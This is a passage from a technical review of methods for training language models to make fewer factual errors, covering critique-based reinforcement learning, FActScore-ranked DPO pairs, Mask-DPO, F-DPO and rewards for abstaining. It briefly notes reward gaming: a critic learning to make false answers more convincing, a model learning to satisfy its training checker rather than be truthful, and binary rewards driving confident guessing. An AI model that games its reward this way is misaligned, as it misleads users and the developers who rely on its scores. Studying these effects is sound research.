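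With four agents on two benchmarks, this raised task success by an average of 8.4 percentage points compared with training on corrected actions alone. Success rose in all eight cases, by 1.4 to 27.3 points, and the average gain would be 5.6 without the largest. Training on explanations alone also beat training on corrections alone in every case. For the biography, Zeng and colleagues' method would keep the Vienna sentence and train the model to explain the mistake before rewriting it.

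This is supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers also used it to prepare one agent for GRPO. After reinforcement learning, that agent scored about 5 points higher on new tasks than either an untrained agent or one that had first imitated the larger model's successful runs.

### Turning a critique into rewards on words

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) turns each critique into separate rewards for different parts of the answer. GPT-4o first writes a critique, then marks the good and bad phrases that the critique refers to. Tokens in good phrases get +1, tokens in bad phrases get −1, and all other tokens get 0. A Llama model learns to produce both critiques and labels, and its labels then serve as rewards in PPO.

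In the biography, "in Vienna" would get −1, while true sentences that the critique praised would get +1. PPO also passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens. If the effect shrinks by 5% per token, a word 20 tokens before "Vienna" receives about a third of the penalty, even if it is in a true sentence.

The reward does not include the critique's correction. It makes "Vienna" less likely without indicating that "Prague" is correct, so the model might try another city or leave the place out. Song and colleagues point out that the method reduces the critique to numbers. Losing the correction is a disadvantage in mathematics, but it may be an advantage when the model hasn't learned the correct fact.

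| Task and measure | PPO | Text2Grad |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, word overlap with human summaries (ROUGE-L, 0 to 1) | 0.262 | 0.291 |
| Code, average tasks solved on four benchmarks | 62.5% | 66.1% |
| Instruction following, AlpacaEval win rate | 32.4% | 34.7% |
| Science questions, ARC-Challenge accuracy | 82.7% | 84.4% |

The summaries came from the same 5,000-post dataset that Scheurer and colleagues used for imitation learning from language feedback. When GPT-4o labeled phrases without first explaining its reasoning, the code score fell to 59.2%, below that of ordinary PPO, so writing the critique seems to improve the labels.

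The labels were much less reliable for general questions than for code. GPT-4o agreed with 84% of the reward model's "bad" token labels on code, but only 46% on general questions. The reward model also found just 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o labeled bad on general questions. A factuality reward with those error rates would miss most false claims and penalize many true ones.

### Pooling critiques and training the critic

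*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) puts all the failed attempts in a group, along with their critiques, into one prompt. The model then writes new answers that can combine the better parts of each attempt. If the group's average reward is very low, one successful new answer replaces a failed one before training. The model also earns rewards for revising well.

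Pooling several drafts into one revision could suit biographies, because different drafts often contain different errors. One draft might name the right university but invent a prize, while another gets the prize right but names the wrong university. The revision could combine the true claims from both. If every draft names the wrong university, however, the correction has to come from a critic.

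On chat and writing benchmarks judged by GPT-4o, the method averaged 69.3 with Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.0 for Critique-GRPO. With Llama 3.1 8B, the method averaged 50.2 and Critique-GRPO 40.9, but nearly half of that difference comes from one score that looks inconsistent with the others.

Singh and colleagues train the critic as well. A critique can be correct without helping the model, so the critic earns a reward only when the model's next attempt succeeds. In the chemist example, the critic would learn to use whatever wording led to an error-free biography. The training objective also accounts for how the model will adapt to the critic.

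On MATH-500, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 36.6% after GRPO, 39.6% with fixed, generic advice, and 46.6% with the jointly trained critic. The last two scores are from second attempts, so they do not show that the model improved without help.

How a critic rewarded this way behaves depends on how the developer measures success. If the reward only penalized false claims, the critic could succeed by telling the model to delete almost everything. The critic could also learn to make false answers more convincing if the reward came from raters who miss errors.

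### The evidence on factual errors

None of these experiments counted false statements about the world. Song and colleagues tested models on puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, Zhang and colleagues on mathematics and science, and Singh and colleagues on mathematics, science and programming. Zeng and colleagues measured whether agents completed tasks. Some of the science benchmarks require factual knowledge, but a multiple-choice score doesn't show how often a model invents details when it writes freely.

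Little has been published on training with critiques to reduce factual errors. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) and *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) use reinforcement learning to reduce such errors, but with scores as rewards instead of critiques. The closest test of critiques uses supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

*Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic called FenCE, trained to check each claim against evidence from a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts. When FenCE rejects a claim, the researchers ask the original model, without showing it any evidence, whether the claim is factual. If the model answers "unknown", it deletes the claim. Otherwise, it corrects the claim using the critique. FenCE then scores all the original and revised answers by the share of their claims that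 it judges factual, and training favors the highest-scoring answers.

The table shows what each step added for Llama 3 8B, on biographies of 100 people.

| Training data | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| No further training | 51.0% |
| Original answers, ranked by FenCE | 60.9% |
| Same, plus answers corrected using critiques | 64.4% |
| Same, but deleting claims the model doesn't know | 65.4% |

FenCE's scores alone produced most of the improvement. Corrections based on critiques added 3.5 points, although they also provided more answers to choose from. The last point of improvement is too small to mean much with 100 test prompts. The final model averaged 10.8 errors per biography, down from 17.2, and stated slightly more correct facts, so it did not reduce errors just by stating fewer facts. It wrote less about obscure people and more about famous ones, which suggests that it had learned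 something about which people it could describe accurately.

The researchers looked up claims in the test with the same three tools they used in training, so a different fact-check might show a smaller gain. More rounds of correction kept removing errors from the training answers, but the trained model stopped improving after the third round.

### Why facts may be harder

The critic needs evidence, which in Zeng and colleagues' experiments consisted of each task's correct actions and grading criteria. When the critic didn't have this evidence, the trained agents' success rates fell by an average of 7.5 percentage points. The smallest agent's rate fell from 46.6% to 34.2%, slightly below the 35.9% it reached when it learned only from corrected actions provided by a critic that had the evidence. A critic that checks biographies from memory similarly lacks evidence, and may have learned the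 same falsehoods as the model.

In mathematics, a program can also limit the harm from a bad critique by comparing the final answer with a known one. But if a critique wrongly changes Prague to Vienna in a factual answer, the revision will earn a reward unless someone looks up the claim. The same critic should not supply both the critique and the reward from memory, because one factual error would then corrupt both. The developer can give the critic retrieved documents and have a separate check score the revision.

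Even a correct critique can be harmful in training if it contains a fact the model doesn't know. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, concludes that extra information is safe in training if the model could later work it out for itself, and harmful if the model would have to memorize it. For example, a model can learn from a critique of an algebra mistake to check that step in future, but it would have to memorize where an obscure chemist studied because it can't work that out.

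This makes some features of Critique-GRPO risky for factual training. Its largest gain came from giving extra weight to correct but improbable tokens. Such a token might begin a better solution in mathematics, but in a biography, "Prague" may be improbable because the model doesn't know the answer, and reinforcing it could train the model to guess. Critique-GRPO also removes the penalty for drifting from the starting model. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, a similar penalty helped preserve existing knowledge.

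Critiques limited to deletions avoid some of this risk, as they do in supervised fine-tuning. Limiting which parameters change may also help. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned 1% of the new facts, compared with 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew stayed at 93%, instead of falling to 78%. Nobody seems to have tested this with critiques, but it would suit a developer who wants to change a model's behavior without adding facts.

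Self-distillation can also remove useful hedges from a model's answers. A model that has read "Prague" in a critique can give that answer without "probably", and the model trained to match it may learn the same confident wording without having the information that justified it. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty in mathematical reasoning, and warns that this may lead to confident wrong answers.

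Before adopting any of these methods, a developer can run reinforcement learning twice with the same evidence-based checker, once using only its scores and once using its critiques too. The test should ask about people who are not in the training data, so that memorized corrections cannot improve the result, and it should count both false claims and unnecessary omissions.

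## Building preference pairs with automated fact-checks

Checking long answers by hand is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 for each model-written biography they checked against Wikipedia. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) estimated that checking a biography takes about nine minutes. At that pace, checking the 2,960 biographies they wanted to rank for DPO would have taken about 440 hours. Crowdworkers can give quick overall preferences for less money, but they miss most factual errors. Tian and colleagues therefore used software to check the claims and pick the better answer.

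### Scoring an answer claim by claim

In the FActScore method, a language model splits an answer into short claims that each contain one piece of information. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains two claims. A checker then looks for support for each claim in a chosen source, usually Wikipedia. Whole sentences are too coarse to check because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

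For an answer $y$ with the set of claims $\mathcal{A}_y$, and a source $\mathcal{C}$, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the source supports the claim $a$ and 0 if it doesn't. This is claim-level precision. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts it answers, so refusals don't count.

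The method assumes that it is always clear whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally. Biographies fit the first two assumptions fairly well, which helps explain why so many experiments use them. The third is a simplification, since an invented criminal conviction lowers a biography's score no more than a wrong middle name does.

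When people checked the facts, InstructGPT scored 42.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most famous people to 16% for the most obscure. All the systems tested made more errors later in a biography than at the start.

An automated version of the fact-check estimated models' scores with an error of less than 2%. Those scores were averaged over many biographies, so false claims marked as true offset true claims marked as false. Preference training compares individual answers, where a few wrong verdicts can change which answer is labeled as better.

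### From scores to pairs

The basic procedure is:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model.
2. Split each answer into claims.
3. Check every claim and calculate the share that the source supports.
4. Pair up the answers to each prompt, mark the one with the higher score as preferred, and drop ties.
5. Train the model on the pairs with DPO, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

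Ten answers to a prompt give up to 45 pairs. Suppose a model writes three biographies of the same chemist:

| Biography | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 18 | 90% |
| B | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| C | 24 | 15 | 62.5% |

The scores rank B above A and A above C. Training the model to prefer B to C teaches it to avoid C's nine errors, but also to write less, because B is a quarter of C's length. Training it to prefer B to A is worse, because A is rejected for two errors even though it contains three times as many true claims as B.

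Matching lengths reduces this problem. If the developer keeps only pairs whose claim counts differ by no more than 25%, only the pair A over C remains. These biographies are nearly the same length, but A has two errors and C has nine, so the model can't learn much from the pair except to be more accurate. But the developer has to discard many pairs and sample more answers to replace them.

Without this kind of control, a model can raise its score by stopping early, since errors are more common toward the end of an answer. The original FActScore penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims, which would lower B's score, but researchers sometimes turn this penalty off.

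### Labels from Wikipedia and from the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues tried two ways of scoring claims. In the first, GPT-3.5 extracted the claims and a small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, compared them with Wikipedia. The second used no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 7B answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of answers that agreed with the most common one. If 18 of the 20 answers to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" were "cello", the score was 0.9.

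The wording of the question matters because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could also produce "basketball", which would lower the score even if the model could correctly name his instrument. More seriously, the score measures only how consistent the answers are, so a biography that called Ma a flutist would also get 0.9 for that claim. The method therefore favors biographies about topics on which the model answers consistently, whether or not each claim is right.

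The researchers trained models on biographies of 296 well-known people and on answers to six questions about each of 150 medical conditions. They tested the models on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table shows the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Training | Biographies: correct / incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct / incorrect | Share correct |
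|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's RLHF chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| SFT only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia labels | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, confidence labels | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

The model trained with Wikipedia labels had an error rate 58% lower than the chat version's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. It also made more correct claims than after SFT alone, so the improvement did not come simply from writing less. Training with confidence labels helped less reliably. With the older Llama 1, it raised the share of correct medical claims only from 63.0% to 64.2%, and the number of incorrect claims rose slightly.

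The same training also improved the chat version, from 74.8% to 83.1% on biographies with Wikipedia labels, so developers can add factuality training after ordinary RLHF. The training changed the models' style too. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama 1 as less conversational than the SFT version on 77.5% of 40 questions, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, asked the model whether each claim was true or false and used the probability of "true" as the claim's score. Unlike a consistency score, this can penalize the claim that Ma is a flutist. They then ranked answers by the average score of each answer's claims.

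Untrained models were overconfident when judging whether answers were true, so Zhang and colleagues first trained a copy of the model to do this. They sampled answers to about 82,000 questions, compared them with known correct answers, and trained the copy to label each one true or false. Using the trained evaluator to choose the DPO pairs raised Llama 2 7B's FActScore from 40.5% to 46.5%. Using the untrained evaluator raised it to 42.7%, the same as using Tian and colleagues' confidence labels. Those labels may have done less well here than in Tian and colleagues' own experiments because Zhang and colleagues used far fewer training prompts.

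This method needs no fact-checks of the biographies, but the evaluator still learns from questions with known answers. It is also less reliable on widespread misconceptions, so a model's own judgment is a poor way to remove popular falsehoods it has absorbed. Given one correct and one incorrect answer to a TruthfulQA question, the trained evaluator assigned higher confidence to the correct one only 59% of the time, compared with 85% on common-sense questions.

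### Training on facts the model already knows

One way to improve the pairs is to use better answers as the preferred ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME*. Giving the model relevant documents raised the share of supported claims in its biographies from 39.1% to 55.4%. They then trained the model to prefer these biographies to the ones it wrote without the documents.

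| DPO pairs | Supported claims | Correct / unsupported per biography |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Model's own answers, ranked by FActScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| Answers written with documents preferred to answers from memory | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The more accurate examples made the model much worse. It seems to have learned to write with the detail of someone who has the documents, without learning the facts in them.

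*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Training the model on its own answers raised its factuality score from 49.2% to 77.5%, while training it on a different model's answers raised the score only to 59.4%. When Llama wrote the preferred answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4%.

This fits the finding in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that learning unfamiliar facts through supervised fine-tuning encourages hallucination. Kang and colleagues' 2024 work points to a different goal for training. According to Lin and colleagues, it aims to improve factuality by teaching the model to abstain or give less detail when a question is unfamiliar, without having to teach it the missing facts.

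*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) used SFT instead of DPO to test which facts are best to train on. It compared Wikipedia text with the model's own answers, and it also compared two ways of removing doubtful claims. One kept claims that a reference document supported. The other used a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. This prediction is a rough measure of whether the model represents the claim as true. Each version of a training example had the same number of claims, so that longer examples would not distort the comparison.

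The results for biographies by Mistral 7B were:

| Training data | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1% |
| Wikipedia text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 27% |
| Wikipedia text, claims the probe accepted | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32% |
| Own answers, claims chosen at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 29% |
| Own answers, claims Wikipedia supported | 69.5% | 11.2 | 28% |
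| Own answers, claims the probe accepted | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29% |

Wikipedia text worked about as well as random claims from the model's own answers, including false ones. The probe worked best on the model's own answers, even though the claims it accepted were less accurate than those Wikipedia supported. One possible reason is that Wikipedia would support a lucky guess, such as a correct birthplace, and training on it could encourage more guessing, whereas the probe might reject it. Another is that the probe tended to accept shorter, less specific claims, which are easier to get right.

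The row for random claims shows that writing less and abstaining more account for about half of the 47-point improvement. When it answered, the best version stated roughly 8 supported facts per biography, compared with about 19 before training.

The advantage of familiar facts held for biographies, plots and medical terms, the three subjects tested. The probe still requires some checked examples, since the researchers trained it on claims that an automated checker had labeled. This kind of training also can't supply facts about a field the model has learned nothing about, and at best teaches the model to respond that it lacks the information.

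### Following instructions without adding errors

A general assistant also has to write stories, solve equations and give advice, so training it only to increase the share of supported claims can make it less useful. Lin and colleagues studied this conflict with Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned their standard version on human answers to 3,200 instructions, then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers ranked by how well they followed instructions.

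FLAME changes both stages. The model first classifies each instruction by whether it needs a factual answer. For example, "Please give me a brief history of coffee" needs one, but a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. In SFT, the model imitates human answers for the creative requests and its own earlier answers for the factual ones. This keeps unfamiliar facts out of the training data.

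In DPO, the researchers add a second set of pairs for factual instructions. They sample several answers to each instruction and pair the one with the highest share of supported claims with the one with the lowest. They discard the pair if the answers' instruction-following scores differ by more than 0.5 on a 5-point scale. This should exclude some pairs in which one answer scores higher on accuracy because it leaves out most of what the user asked for.

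For the win rate in the table, GPT-4 compared each version's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval instructions with those of the model given standard training. The other columns cover biographies.

| Training | Win rate | Supported claims | Correct / unsupported per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 27.1% | 44.7% | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Same, plus instruction pairs (standard) | 50.0% | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 |
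| Same SFT, plus factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 47.1% | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Same SFT, plus both kinds of pair | 51.7% | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 |
| FLAME: changed SFT, plus both kinds of pair | 51.2% | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 |

Training on instruction pairs made the model more helpful and wordier, and added eight unsupported claims per biography. Training on factuality pairs alone removed about three, but raised the win rate less. FLAME kept the win rate of standard training and raised the share of supported claims by 5.6 percentage points. It tended to write less about obscure people but still gave details about famous ones.

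However, more than half of the FLAME model's claims remained unsupported. The original pretrained model, given a few sample biographies to imitate, scored 53.1%, higher than any of the fine-tuned versions. FLAME therefore reduced the loss of factual accuracy from instruction training but did not eliminate it.

### Ignoring the wrong parts of a pair

Even a well-matched pair gives the model some wrong training signals. Preferring biography A to C makes all of A more likely, including its two false claims, and all of C less likely, including its 15 true ones. Gu and colleagues' method, Mask-DPO, excludes both sets of claims from the loss.

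The logarithm of an answer's probability is the sum of the logarithms for its sentences $s_1, s_2, \dots$, so the training can leave some sentences out. Mask-DPO replaces the two quantities in the DPO loss with

$$M_w = \beta\sum_{i:\,s_i\text{ true}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_{<i})}, \qquad M_l = \beta\sum_{j:\,s_j\text{ false}}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_j\mid x,s_{<j})}$$

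and minimizes $-\mathbb{E}[\log\sigma(M_w-M_l)]$. The first sum covers only true sentences in the preferred answer, and the second covers only false sentences in the rejected one. Here $s_{<i}$ means the sentences before $s_i$, and the other symbols have the same meanings as in ordinary DPO. If each claim in the example had its own sentence, training would make A's 18 true claims more likely and C's nine false ones less likely, and ignore the rest.

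On questions about topics absent from the training data, ordinary DPO raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 49.2% to 68.4%, and DPO with masking raised it to 77.5%. The checker that produced these scores had also labeled the training data. Under FActScore, a different checker, the model's score rose from 19.4% to 23.4% with ordinary DPO and to 25.6% with masking. Masking's advantage over ordinary DPO shrank from about 9 points to about 2.

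Masking whole sentences is also imprecise when a sentence mixes true and false claims. Masking individual claims would be more accurate, but it would require mapping each claim back to the words that express it.

Gu and colleagues also tested how best to distribute a fixed number of training questions across topics. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. Developers should therefore collect questions about more people before collecting more questions about each person. Training on topics close to the test topics, as measured by Llama's internal representations, helped more than training on distant ones. The researchers suggest that training on one topic also adjusts how the model separates it from related topics.

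### Correcting human comparisons

Many developers already have large sets of comparisons collected for general quality, in which the preferred answer is sometimes the less accurate one. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects such pairs with a method called F-DPO.

GPT-4o-mini gives each answer an error label $e$, which is 0 if the answer is factual and 1 if it isn't. If the preferred answer has an error and the rejected one doesn't, F-DPO swaps them. It then changes the DPO loss to

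$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)-\beta\lambda\,(e_l-e_w)\big)\big]$$

where $h_\theta$ is the reward that the policy implies for an answer, as in ordinary DPO, and $\lambda$ sets the size of an extra margin. After the swap, $e_l-e_w$ is 1 if only the rejected answer has an error and 0 otherwise. Pairs with equal labels therefore train as usual.

The researchers recommend $\lambda=100$ for F-DPO. With $\beta=0.1$, the model then has to favor the factual answer by an extra 10 before the loss falls to the value at which ordinary DPO starts. When the gap between the two answers reaches 5, ordinary DPO pushes them apart at under 1% of full strength, while F-DPO still pushes at 99%.

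The training set had 45,000 pairs, some with errors that a language model had inserted into correct answers. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini scored answers to held-out prompts below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

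Ordinary DPO raised this rate in five of the seven models tested. F-DPO lowered it in all but Gemma 2 2B, where the rate was still lower than with ordinary DPO. For Qwen3 8B, most of the reduction came from the margin, which alone lowered the rate from 30.2% to 15.0%. Swapping labels alone lowered it to 28.0%, and the two together lowered it to 8.4%.

The gains were much smaller on other benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, where most models already had low rates, F-DPO made little difference, and Qwen3 8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered its score to 47.2%.

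F-DPO is easy to try because it reuses existing comparisons, but a single label per answer is crude. Biographies A and C would both get an error label, so F-DPO would keep the rater's preference between them. Swapping also does not address the problem of unfamiliar facts, because the newly preferred answer may come from another model.

### Combining imperfect checkers

If one checker is unreliable, a developer can require two to agree. Suppose each checker picks the better answer in 75% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. Both are then right on 56% of pairs and both wrong on 6%. Keeping only the pairs where they agree discards 37.5% of the data but raises the accuracy of the remaining labels to 90%. Real checkers often make the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

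*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) uses two automated checkers to build preference pairs of summaries. One measures how similar a summary is in meaning to the source document, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. The researchers discarded 27% to 37% of pairs because the checkers disagreed.

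They also made the summaries in each pair nearly identical, for example by taking the two most probable summaries from one search. Like length matching, this leaves fewer differences in style for the model to learn. For BART, a summarization model that predates today's chatbots, training on near-identical pairs raised a separate consistency score from 61.9 to 86.6, while pairs with much less similar wording raised it to only 72.0. With near-identical pairs but only the better of the two checkers, the score reached 79.7.

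Newer models gained much less on the same news articles, with Llama 3.2 3B improving by 2.6 points and a small DeepSeek model by 0.7. Discarding disagreements did not always help. GPT-4o-mini, which tended to prefer more detail, rated the trained models' summaries lower in overall quality than the supervised models' in seven of eight comparisons. These results concern factual consistency, so they don't show whether the same filter would work for claims about the world.

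Using a different checker for the final test matters as much as combining checkers for training, because the model may have learned to score well on the checker used in training in ways that have little to do with truth. Tian and colleagues had people check their Llama 1 model's answers. The share of correct claims in biographies rose by 26 percentage points in the human check and 25 in the automated one. On medical questions, it rose by 18 points in the human check and 27 in the automated one, so the automated checker overstated the gain by about half.

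F-DPO's main results are harder to interpret because GPT-4o-mini both labeled the training data and graded the answers. Its scores correlated well with human scores on a sample (0.8), but they reflected more than factual accuracy. For example, it gave a factuality score of 1 to an answer that agreed to help break encryption and 9 to one that refused.

### True claims that Wikipedia omits

A claim can be true and still have no support in Wikipedia. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that human checkers had marked unsupported in answers from Perplexity, an AI search engine. One was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for *Românul*. This appears on Wikipedia's page about *Românul* but not on its page about Arbore, so the checker missed it. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which his page didn't mention. Training on such verdicts teaches the model to leave out true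 facts that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

An automated fact-check can mark a true claim as an error because the reference source omits it. This problem is small for famous people but large for obscure ones, about whom models hallucinate most. Tian and colleagues included only people and medical conditions with their own Wikipedia pages. A developer building a medical or legal assistant would need a different source, and would have to check what that source omits before counting unsupported claims as errors.

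### Fewer errors or fewer facts

The share of supported claims can rise even when a model makes fewer correct claims or more unsupported ones. On biographies, Mask-DPO cut unsupported claims per answer from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. With self-alignment, Llama 2 made more correct claims (12.1, up from 8.8) but also more unsupported ones (14.4, up from 12.7), so users would see more errors despite the better ratio. Developers should therefore track both counts and decide how many true claims they are willing to lose to remove a false one.

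Neither count determines what to do when the model knows almost nothing about the person. FActScore leaves refusals out of its average, so it can't be used to rank "I don't know" against biography C. The developer has to decide separately which of the two to prefer.

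## Setting rewards for right answers, wrong answers and admitted ignorance

Whether a model should say "I don't know" depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $k$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p-(1-p)k$ on average. That beats abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With no penalty for wrong answers ($k=0$), answering always has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance, even when the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right. With $k=1$, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%. This threshold rises to 75% with $k=3$ and 90% with $k=9$.

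Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Developers who compete on these benchmarks therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues think this is why models still guess after post-training, and they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests would change that incentive.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75% confident, and would give the matching penalty, which is $t/(1-t)$ for a threshold $t$. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) Some exams have used similar penalties, including older versions of the SAT. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores higher under some penalties and a bold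 one under others, whereas a model that is told the threshold can adjust to it.

### Rewarding only correct answers

GRPO scores each response against the others in its group, so the reward for abstaining matters as much as the reward for being right. Suppose a model responds to one question eight times, giving two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions.

| Answer | Right-or-not reward | GRPO score | Three-way reward | GRPO score |
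|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Abstention | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

When the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, training discourages abstentions as strongly as wrong answers. In a group with no right answers, every score is zero. The model can therefore sometimes gain by guessing, but never by abstaining.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested both rewards by training Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions. They evaluated it on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives the averages.

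| Training | From memory: right / wrong / abstained | With retrieved documents: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% / 53% / 15% | 38% / 54% / 8% |
| SFT on correct answers | 25% / 75% / 0% | 41% / 59% / 0% |
| GRPO, right-or-not reward | 37% / 63% / 0% | 52% / 48% / 0% |
| GRPO, three-way reward | 31% / 21% / 49% | 44% / 19% / 37% |

When the model answered from memory, rewarding only correctness eliminated abstentions, which had been 15% of answers. Correct answers rose by about 5 percentage points and wrong ones by about 10. When the model could consult documents, the same reward lowered the share of wrong answers because the model learned to find more correct ones. Rewarding only correctness is therefore most harmful when the model cannot find the answer.

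Song, Shi and Zhao called this kind of side effect a "hallucination tax" in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025), which *From Refuse to Richness* cites. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also warns that right-or-wrong rewards often worsen calibration and lead to more wrong answers on subjects outside the training data.

The evidence from reasoning models, which write out long working before answering, is messier. Developers train many of them with reinforcement learning on problems where only the final answer counts. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared DeepSeek-V3 with its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. On TruthfulQA, V3 was truthful 53% of the time and R1 45%. On HaluEval, where a model picks the factual answer from a pair, V3 scored 71% and R1 52%.

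Several smaller reasoning models did much worse, with one scoring 12% on HaluEval. But these models had learned by imitating R1's answers, not by reinforcement learning. Guessing would score 50%, so that score also suggests a problem other than ignorance, such as failing to follow the answer format. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 outscored GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's hallucination benchmarks, so training a model to reason does not always make it less truthful.

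A more direct test found almost no effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, trained a small Qwen model with ordinary GRPO on mathematics and factual questions. Its HaluEval score rose from 48% to 51%, and its TruthfulQA score from 18.5% to 19.6%. This may be because the model seldom abstained to begin with, so training could not make it abstain much less.

Li and Ng also point out that a model that always gives the same wrong answer can get stuck on it, since it never earns a reward. In GRPO, penalizing wrong answers doesn't solve this on its own, because a group of equally wrong answers gives no training signal unless at least one response is correct or abstains.

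### Giving abstention its own score

When the model answered without documents, the three-way reward cut wrong answers from 53% to 21%, and the model gave almost as many right answers as before training. On hard questions that almost no method could answer, Wei and colleagues found that this model abstained 84.5% of the time and answered the rest wrongly, while the model trained with the right-or-not reward was wrong nearly every time.

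With a penalty of $k$, an abstention scores above the group average only when right answers make up less than $k/(1+k)$ of the attempted answers, the same threshold as before. In the example above, two of six attempts were right, which is below the 50% threshold, so the abstentions scored +0.30. With six right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention would score −0.90.

An older approach is to find the questions a model can't answer and train it by imitation to say "I don't know" to them. Wei and colleagues did this by sampling 256 answers to each question and changing the target answer to "I don't know" if none was right. The resulting model abstained too often in other subjects. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it abstained on 91% of the problems, although the original model could solve 83% of them. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained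 on 3% and solved 85%.

Using the same list of unanswerable questions to reward abstentions in GRPO did not improve on the plain three-way reward. Wei and colleagues suspect that the list goes out of date as the model learns. The answers in each GRPO group come from the current model, so they are always up to date.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If the reward for abstaining is $a$, answering gives a higher expected reward when the probability of being right, $p$, exceeds $(1+a)/2$. The table shows results on CRAG with documents provided.

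| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
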